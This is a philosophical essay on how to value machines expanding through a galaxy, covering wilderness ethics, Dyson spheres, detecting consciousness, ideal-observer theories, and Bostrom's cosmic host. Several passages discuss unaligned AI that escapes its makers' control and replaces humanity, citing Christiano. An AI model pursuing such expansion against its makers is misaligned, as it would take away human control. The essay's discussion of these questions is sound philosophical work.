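Others think untouched worlds have value that settlement would destroy. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, notes that many people see reasons to prevent extinctions apart from any benefit to humans. One possible basis is ecocentrism, which focuses on wholes such as species, ecosystems and landscapes. According to Likavčan, the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan extends similar ideas to other planets. Sullivan borrows the philosopher Holmes Rolston's view that each world is a project of nature that nobody could replicate, and concludes that people should not harm any of them physically or biologically. He opposes making Mars habitable because he thinks people lack the wisdom to do it well and any mistake would last for ever.

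Sullivan's argument is strongest for a world like Mars, which is unique and may hold traces of life. His rule is much harder to defend for an asteroid on course to hit a city. Deflecting the asteroid with a bomb would harm it and so break the rule, but hardly anyone would let the city be destroyed to spare it. The argument is also weaker for things that exist in large numbers, since anyone who thinks that the billionth Alice adds little could say the same of the billionth cratered moon.

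Likavčan rejects the idea that space is a wilderness apart from us. Some of the chemical ingredients of life formed in space, so the solar system is more like a building site, with the Earth as one of the works in progress. Conservation is then an option people can choose case by case, not an absolute duty.

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that people use at most an eighth of the solar system's exploitable material while economic growth remains exponential. Their argument does not assume that untouched worlds have final value. One eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is over a million times the Earth's known reserves of iron ore. If use grew by 3.5 per cent a year, people would reach the limit in about 400 years and use up the rest in three more doublings, which would take only 60 years. People would have longer to respond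 in a whole galaxy, where a disc of settlements that took a million years to cover an eighth of the stars would need another 1.8 million to cover the rest.

Crawford asks when, in Earth's past, it would have become wrong for aliens to settle here. Had they arrived three billion years ago, they would have found only microbes, and humans would probably never have evolved. No human would have been worse off, because none would have existed. Still, many people would feel that something had been lost, and they should feel the same about worlds where life has only just begun. This concern gives much less reason to spare worlds where life could never start.

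Someone who values both settlement and untouched worlds must decide how much of the galaxy to settle. If each settled system adds a fixed amount of value and each untouched system adds another fixed amount, the best plan is to settle everything or nothing, depending on which amount is larger. Settling only a small part of the galaxy is best only if at least one of the two values has diminishing returns. For example, if each untouched system is worth 1 unit and *n* settled systems are together worth 1,000√*n*, the best number to settle is 250,000 out of 100 billion. These numbers are invented, but any limit on how much good more settlements can do will push the answer toward settling fewer systems.

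Timing is also a reason to start small within our galaxy. The Milky Way's stars will stay within reach, and most of their mass will remain available. People could still settle an untouched system in a million years if nobody else took it first, but settling it would permanently end its untouched state.

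## What would an observer from outside conclude?

In a 1964 letter to *Scientific American*, the physicist Freeman Dyson described two things intelligence might do in a galaxy. It might produce small, widely separated groups of philosopher-kings who share their wisdom at leisure, or it might become a "cancer of purposeless technological exploitation" that sweeps from star to star. *Greening the Heavens* (Moynihan, 2020), a history of ideas about settling space, quotes the letter and reports that Dyson thought such a cancer could fill a galaxy in a few million years. According to Centauri Dreams, such an expansion should be observable from a distance.

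An observer in another galaxy would have nothing to gain from case B, and so might judge it more fairly than the people who launched the machines. But the observer might not detect the machines, might not know whether any of them are conscious, or might judge them by a standard that we have no reason to accept.

### What would show up from a distance?

Four years before the letter, Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, had proposed a way to look for advanced civilisations. If a civilisation surrounded its star with solar collectors, it would use the starlight and then have to get rid of the same amount of energy as heat. For a shell of radius *R* and temperature *T* that radiates from its outer surface,

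*L* = 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴,

where *L* is the star's power and σ is a physical constant. A shell around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance would have a temperature of about 5°C. The Sun shines most brightly at a wavelength of about 0.5 micrometres, which is visible light, but the shell would shine most brightly at about 10 micrometres, in the infrared. A galaxy full of such shells would look dim to the eye and bright to an infrared telescope.

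Centauri Dreams' *Searching for Dyson Spheres* (2008) describes the retired physicist Richard Carrigan's search of infrared satellite data, in which dusty old stars could be mistaken for Dyson spheres. If one star in a million had a sphere and one in a thousand had enough dust to look like it did, only about one candidate in a thousand would be artificial. Centauri Dreams' *Eternal Monuments Among the Stars* (2012) lists other possible signs of a civilization, including strange chemicals in a star's spectrum, gamma rays from burning antimatter, and huge artificial objects passing in front of a star.

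Case B need not produce any of these. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light, which carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. Launching 100 billion of them over ten million years would take an average of 14 gigawatts, roughly the output of fourteen large nuclear reactors. The galaxy's stars emit about 10³⁷ watts, so an observer in another galaxy would not notice the expansion even if building the probes took a million times as much energy as launching them.

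In a 1983 passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Freitas similarly concluded that observations so far could rule out only civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like" technology, and that millions of others might exist unseen. Dyson's cancer would be visible because it used so much energy, not because it was purposeless, and a galaxy crowded with happy people might use just as much energy.

The science fiction writer Stanisław Lem suggested that advanced technology might blend into its surroundings so well that we would mistake it for nature. But *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 essay, points out that any computing system has to radiate waste heat, which limits how large a hidden one can be.

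The observer would also probably not see the machines while they were spreading. If they take ten million years to fill a galaxy that is ten billion years old, they are spreading for only a thousandth of its history. An observer who looked at a random moment would almost certainly see the galaxy before they started or after they finished.

### Where is the patient?

A tumour is bad because it harms an organism. Neither fast growth nor using up the surrounding material is enough to make something a disease. A chick embryo grows quickly and consumes nearly all the yolk in its egg, but it isn't a cancer. Dyson's comparison applies to case B only if the machines harm a host.

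The galaxy is a poor candidate. Its stars don't keep one another alive as organs do, and nothing goes badly for the galaxy if machines take its moons apart. (Someone who gives moral status to whole landscapes might disagree.)

The comparison with cancer works better if the patient is the civilisation that built the machines. The machines come from it, as cancer cells come from the patient's own body, and they might escape its control and consume what it lives on. But if they stay under control and use only material that nobody else wants, they don't harm the civilisation as cancer harms a patient.

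Living worlds in the machines' path could also be hosts, though the machines would then be more like an infection or an invading army than a cancer. The harm would be just as real if the invaders were happy. The people who could have lived in the galaxy if the machines hadn't taken it first can't be patients, because they never exist, though their absence may make the universe worse.

If the galaxy is lifeless and the makers lose nothing, the machines have nobody to harm, and mere growth would be a waste at worst. Only the word "purposeless" in Dyson's phrase still counts against it, and we can't tell whether growth has a purpose from how fast it spreads. Moynihan describes an alternative that Dyson proposed in 1972, in which a civilisation grows trees on comets and spreads from star to star, achieving "the greening of the galaxy". The trees might spread as far as the cancer.

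### Could the observer tell whether anyone was there?

In another part of his 1964 letter, reprinted in Scientific American's *50 Years Ago*, Dyson wrote that our imagined detectors "detect technology rather than intelligence", and inferring consciousness is a further step.

Two galaxies could have identical computers around every star but use them differently. In one, the computers simulate conscious people who fall in love, argue and make discoveries. In the other, they perform pointless calculations and nobody feels anything. Both galaxies would absorb the same starlight and give off the same heat, because the equation for the shell doesn't include what the energy was used for. An observer who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that anyone in a galaxy was conscious should still think so after measuring its heat. The measurement also wouldn't help the observer tell whether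 any conscious inhabitants were happy or in agony.

Better evidence would help, but machines without experiences could produce most of it too.

| What the observer finds | Why it might suggest minds | How machines that feel nothing could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | Thinking uses energy | All computing uses energy |
| Untouched worlds among settled ones | Someone may be protecting them | A rule for copying may skip them |
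| Different structures around different stars | Different societies may have built them | Local materials or copying errors may vary |
| Broadcasts about joy and grief | The speakers may be describing their lives | They may be replaying recordings |
| Complete plans of the machines | Their design may resemble a brain | Resembling a brain may not be enough |

An observer could easily be wrong to take untouched worlds as a sign of conscience, because viruses and bacteria can also leave resources unused. A biologist commenting at Centauri Dreams describes a virus called lambda, which lies dormant in some of the bacteria it infects and stops other copies of the virus from multiplying there. Some bacteria also release chemicals that signal how crowded they are, and reproduce at a different rate when the signal gets stronger.

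Broadcasts about feelings would be more persuasive, though how much more depends on why machines that felt nothing might send them. Suppose the observer starts with even odds that the machines are conscious, and conscious machines would have a 90 per cent chance of sending such a broadcast. If machines that felt nothing would have only a 1 per cent chance, a broadcast raises the probability of consciousness to about 99 per cent. But if unfeeling machines carry human archives, or were designed to win sympathy, their chance might be 60 per cent. The same broadcast then raises the probability of consciousness only to 60 per cent.

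Even the machines' complete plans might not settle whether they can feel. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we could know everything about how a bat's brain works and still not know what it is like to be a bat. A functionalist, who thinks that the right organisation is enough for a mind, could learn a great deal from the plans, whereas someone who thinks that only living tissue can feel would conclude from the same plans that the machines felt nothing. People are confident that dogs feel pain partly because dogs share our ancestry and much of our anatomy, but a distant observer would share neither with the machines.

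*What can we say about the cosmic host* reports a suggestion by the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković that consciousness may be useful mainly for dealing with surprises, so a civilisation that had adapted completely to its surroundings might gradually lose it. If so, an observer who knew that the builders were conscious could not assume that their descendants were too.

### Whose standard?

Suppose two careful observers learn all the facts about a galaxy where the machines carry conscious people who all live the same happy life. One observer belongs to a species much like ours, and the other to a species that lives in vast colonies of nearly identical sisters. Whether they must agree about the galaxy's value depends on what it means to judge from outside.

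The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He thought any rational being could see this. He also argued that the good consists of pleasant experience. If he was right about both, the observers must agree that the galaxy is wonderful, because each copy feels as much pleasure as the first. But the observers could both be impartial and still disagree about whether variety matters.

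Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) says that people become more objective by degrees, as they step back from their own position and ask what still seems true. He argued that pain is still bad when seen this way, since anyone has a reason to want it to stop, whoever is feeling it. But some reasons, such as a climber's reason to reach a summit, depend on a particular person's aims. On his view, the observers should agree that it would be terrible if the machines were in agony. It is much less clear that stepping back would settle what each additional copy of a happy life is worth.

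In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call something right is to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. His ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everything, favours no one, has no particular passions, is consistent, and is "otherwise normal". This observer would know whether the machines were conscious, which removes the previous difficulty. But what is normal for a human may not be normal for a member of the colony. If ideal observers from the two species reacted differently, neither reaction would count as the objective verdict under Firth's definition.

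Forethought notes that on many philosophical views, what is objectively valuable is what we would want if we were ideally reflective. Carlsmith doubts that even humans would agree after such reflection. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups are alike in most ways, but given the power to remake the universe, one would fill it with bliss and the other might prefer it empty. Moral theories diverge widely in cases like Case B. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares such theories to train lines that share the same track through the city and then split.

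Carlsmith reports one explanation for this, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone with false beliefs about the world makes predictions that fail, but nothing comparable happens to someone with the wrong values. The two observers would therefore probably agree about the galaxy's temperature long before they agreed about its worth.

The philosopher Sharon Street goes further and argues that value depends on the attitudes of those who do the valuing. Natural selection strongly influenced what humans value, and it favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. If moral truths existed independently of anyone's attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our attitudes to match them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains that, on this view, a different course of evolution could lead to different moral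 facts. Charles Darwin had similarly thought that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried females would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. On Street's view, the observer from the colony who admires a galaxy of identical sisters and the humanlike observer who finds it dull could both be right.

Some values are less vulnerable to this argument than others. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence. Caring equally about distant strangers is a poor way to spread one's genes, so natural selection doesn't easily explain why people believe in it. But this belief could be a by-product of reasoning abilities that evolved for other purposes, and a belief with no evolutionary explanation could still be false.

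The argument is also limited, because knowing where a taste for variety came from should make us less sure of it but doesn't show that identical lives are just as good. Dale and Saad compare this to discovering that your belief that baobab trees are native to Australia came from a pill designed to produce it. You would lose your reason for the belief, but it may still be true. The observer from the colony should be equally suspicious of its own taste for sameness.

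In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death, Bernard Williams argued that people who call humanity insignificant to the universe make the same mistake as those who call it significant, because both assume that the universe has a point of view. In his view, we value human beings from our own point of view and don't need anyone else's permission. He imagined benevolent aliens who know better than we do and want to manage our lives for the greater good, and he thought the proper response to a human who supported them was to ask which side that person was on.

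On this view, the two observers have no common standard that would require them to agree, and neither judges from the point of view of the universe. Williams was right that our concerns can be legitimate without a cosmic spectator. But Sidgwick's "if I may say so" suggests that he didn't believe in a spectator either. People can count a stranger's pain equally with their own without believing in one. Loyalty to humans doesn't show that suffering among the machines wouldn't matter, because it would matter to the machines, and we could care about it from our own human point of view.

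### Two worlds that nobody sees

Sidgwick thought beauty would have no value if nobody could ever contemplate it. G. E. Moore disagreed. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked readers to imagine two worlds, one with the most beautiful mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and the other a heap of filth. Nobody has ever seen either world, and nobody ever will. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful one to exist.

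If Moore was right, a galaxy of elegant machines might have value even if nobody in it felt anything. But his test is hard to perform properly. To compare his beautiful world with his ugly one, we have to picture them both, and he asks us to leave out the pleasure or disgust we feel when we do. Disgust also probably evolved to protect people from disease, so a species that evolved differently might prefer the ugly world.

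The test is fairer if choosing the beautiful world harms someone. Suppose you could bring it into existence instead of the foul one, but only if a stranger suffered a severe headache for a day. Most people would probably refuse, even if they would choose the beautiful world when no one was harmed. This suggests that they value unseen beauty mainly as a tie-breaker. Moore seems to have moved in this direction. Later in the same book he wrote that unseen beauty has almost no value compared with the enjoyment of it, and by 1912 he doubted that anything could be good in itself without some consciousness.

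A tiny value can still add up. If an unseen beautiful star system were worth one ten-billionth of a human life, 100 billion of them would be worth ten lives, which is far too little to justify a project that put many people at risk.

### If the machines were someone else's

Suppose we were the outside observers and saw machines spreading through a nearby galaxy. Before calling them valuable, we would want to know whether they had destroyed planets with life, whether any of them were conscious, how their lives went, and what they would do next.

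The AI researcher Paul Christiano shows why the last point is separate. In 2018, he asked when an AI that doesn't share our aims would still be a good successor to humanity. As *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* explains, he distinguished moral patienthood from moral desirability. A moral patient is a being with moral status, while a being is morally desirable if we should be glad of what it chooses to do. A being can easily have one property without the other. The machines might be very happy and intend to turn the Earth into more of themselves, or they might feel nothing and spend their time deflecting asteroids from inhabited planets.

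Christiano worries that people will confuse the two, especially if companies build AIs that are good at seeming sympathetic. He thinks people too readily compare AIs to children, whom we expect to surprise us and hope to be proud of. We could just as well compare them to corporations, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing some strange goal derived from profit. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that low estimates of such AIs' worth often rest on another stereotype, the machine that pursues only paperclips. Both warnings apply to the machines seen through the telescope, since we have seen only that they spread.

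Christiano counts an AI as a good successor only if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of human extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and an AI that does what people want is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms might recover about 25 per cent of the value that people lose by building them, but he thought that further reflection could change this estimate to anything from zero to over 90 per cent. An average of 25 per cent might mean that every such future is mediocre, or that one in four is superb and the rest are worthless. Learning which AIs would produce the superb futures would help only in the second case.

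He thinks some of them probably would be good successors, and argues for this from the golden rule. If we met aliens who had evolved much as we did, we would want them to treat us decently, so we should be willing to do the same for them. He would still much rather build an AI that leaves people in charge, because they could then think longer and hand over control later if they wanted to.

We can also use the golden rule to check our judgement of case B. Suppose we had to evaluate the machines before learning whether they came from Earth. Anyone who would call a stranger's empty probes a cancer should say the same about ours. If we would excuse our own because they carry our books and our names, we are valuing a connection to ourselves. That may be a good reason for us to care, but an observer without that connection needn't share it.

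One reader of Christiano's essay drew the harsher conclusion that an expanding AI with no moral value of its own could be much worse than a nuclear war that only ended humanity, because it might also destroy any valuable alien life within our reach. Suppose that another civilisation would settle a million star systems if we died in a nuclear war, but that if we built such an AI, its machines would get there first and fill those systems with copies that feel nothing. Humanity would be extinct in both cases, but the AI would also prevent the other civilisation's million settlements.

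### Answering to the neighbours

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asks whether we should try to act in ways that other advanced minds would approve of. By the "cosmic host" he means whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale. It might include civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent machines, gods, or people running a simulation in which we live. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite, and that its members might have norms, much as countries have conventions about war.

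Bostrom gives three kinds of moral reason to respect the host's norms. The norms might be part of what morality is. We might owe the host some deference, as a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else asks. Or the host might know more about ethics than we do. Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be a better judge of moral truth than the average member of the host.

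The norms might limit how much of the galaxy our machines could take. Bostrom expects a good "cosmic citizen" to cooperate and to use only some of its resources for its own purposes. A civilisation that always wanted more would be a worse neighbour than one that could be satisfied. He considers humans fairly easy to satisfy, since most of us would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

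Members of the host might disagree about how much say each should have. Bostrom lists several possible rules, including one vote per person, one per civilisation and one per unit of energy. Suppose one civilisation fills a galaxy with 100 billion conscious copies of a single person, and another consists of eight billion different people. The copies would have about 93 per cent of the votes if each person had one, and half if each civilisation did. Bostrom thinks we shouldn't simply insist on the rule we find fairest, but if everyone deferred in this way, nobody would ever choose a rule.

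*What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that his argument depends on five assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos. Those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five hold with a probability of about a third. The essay also distinguishes norms from domination. If the strongest civilisation can impose a rule while giving up almost nothing, the others may be wise to obey, but that doesn't make the rule a shared norm.

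The most influential beings also may not be the wisest. If civilisations gain influence at the largest scale by spreading, the host may consist mainly of those that spread most eagerly, and their approval of case B would then be poor evidence that it was good. Bostrom allows that cosmic norms might reflect the preferences of the powerful, but then his claim that the host knows best needs independent support. He also admits that, unless the host contacts us, we may be able to learn its opinions only through our own thinking.

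The comparison with the sleeping compartment needs only other passengers, not a host, wise or otherwise. If anyone lives where our machines are going, they have their own interests, and we can find out what those are by looking before the machines start to dig.
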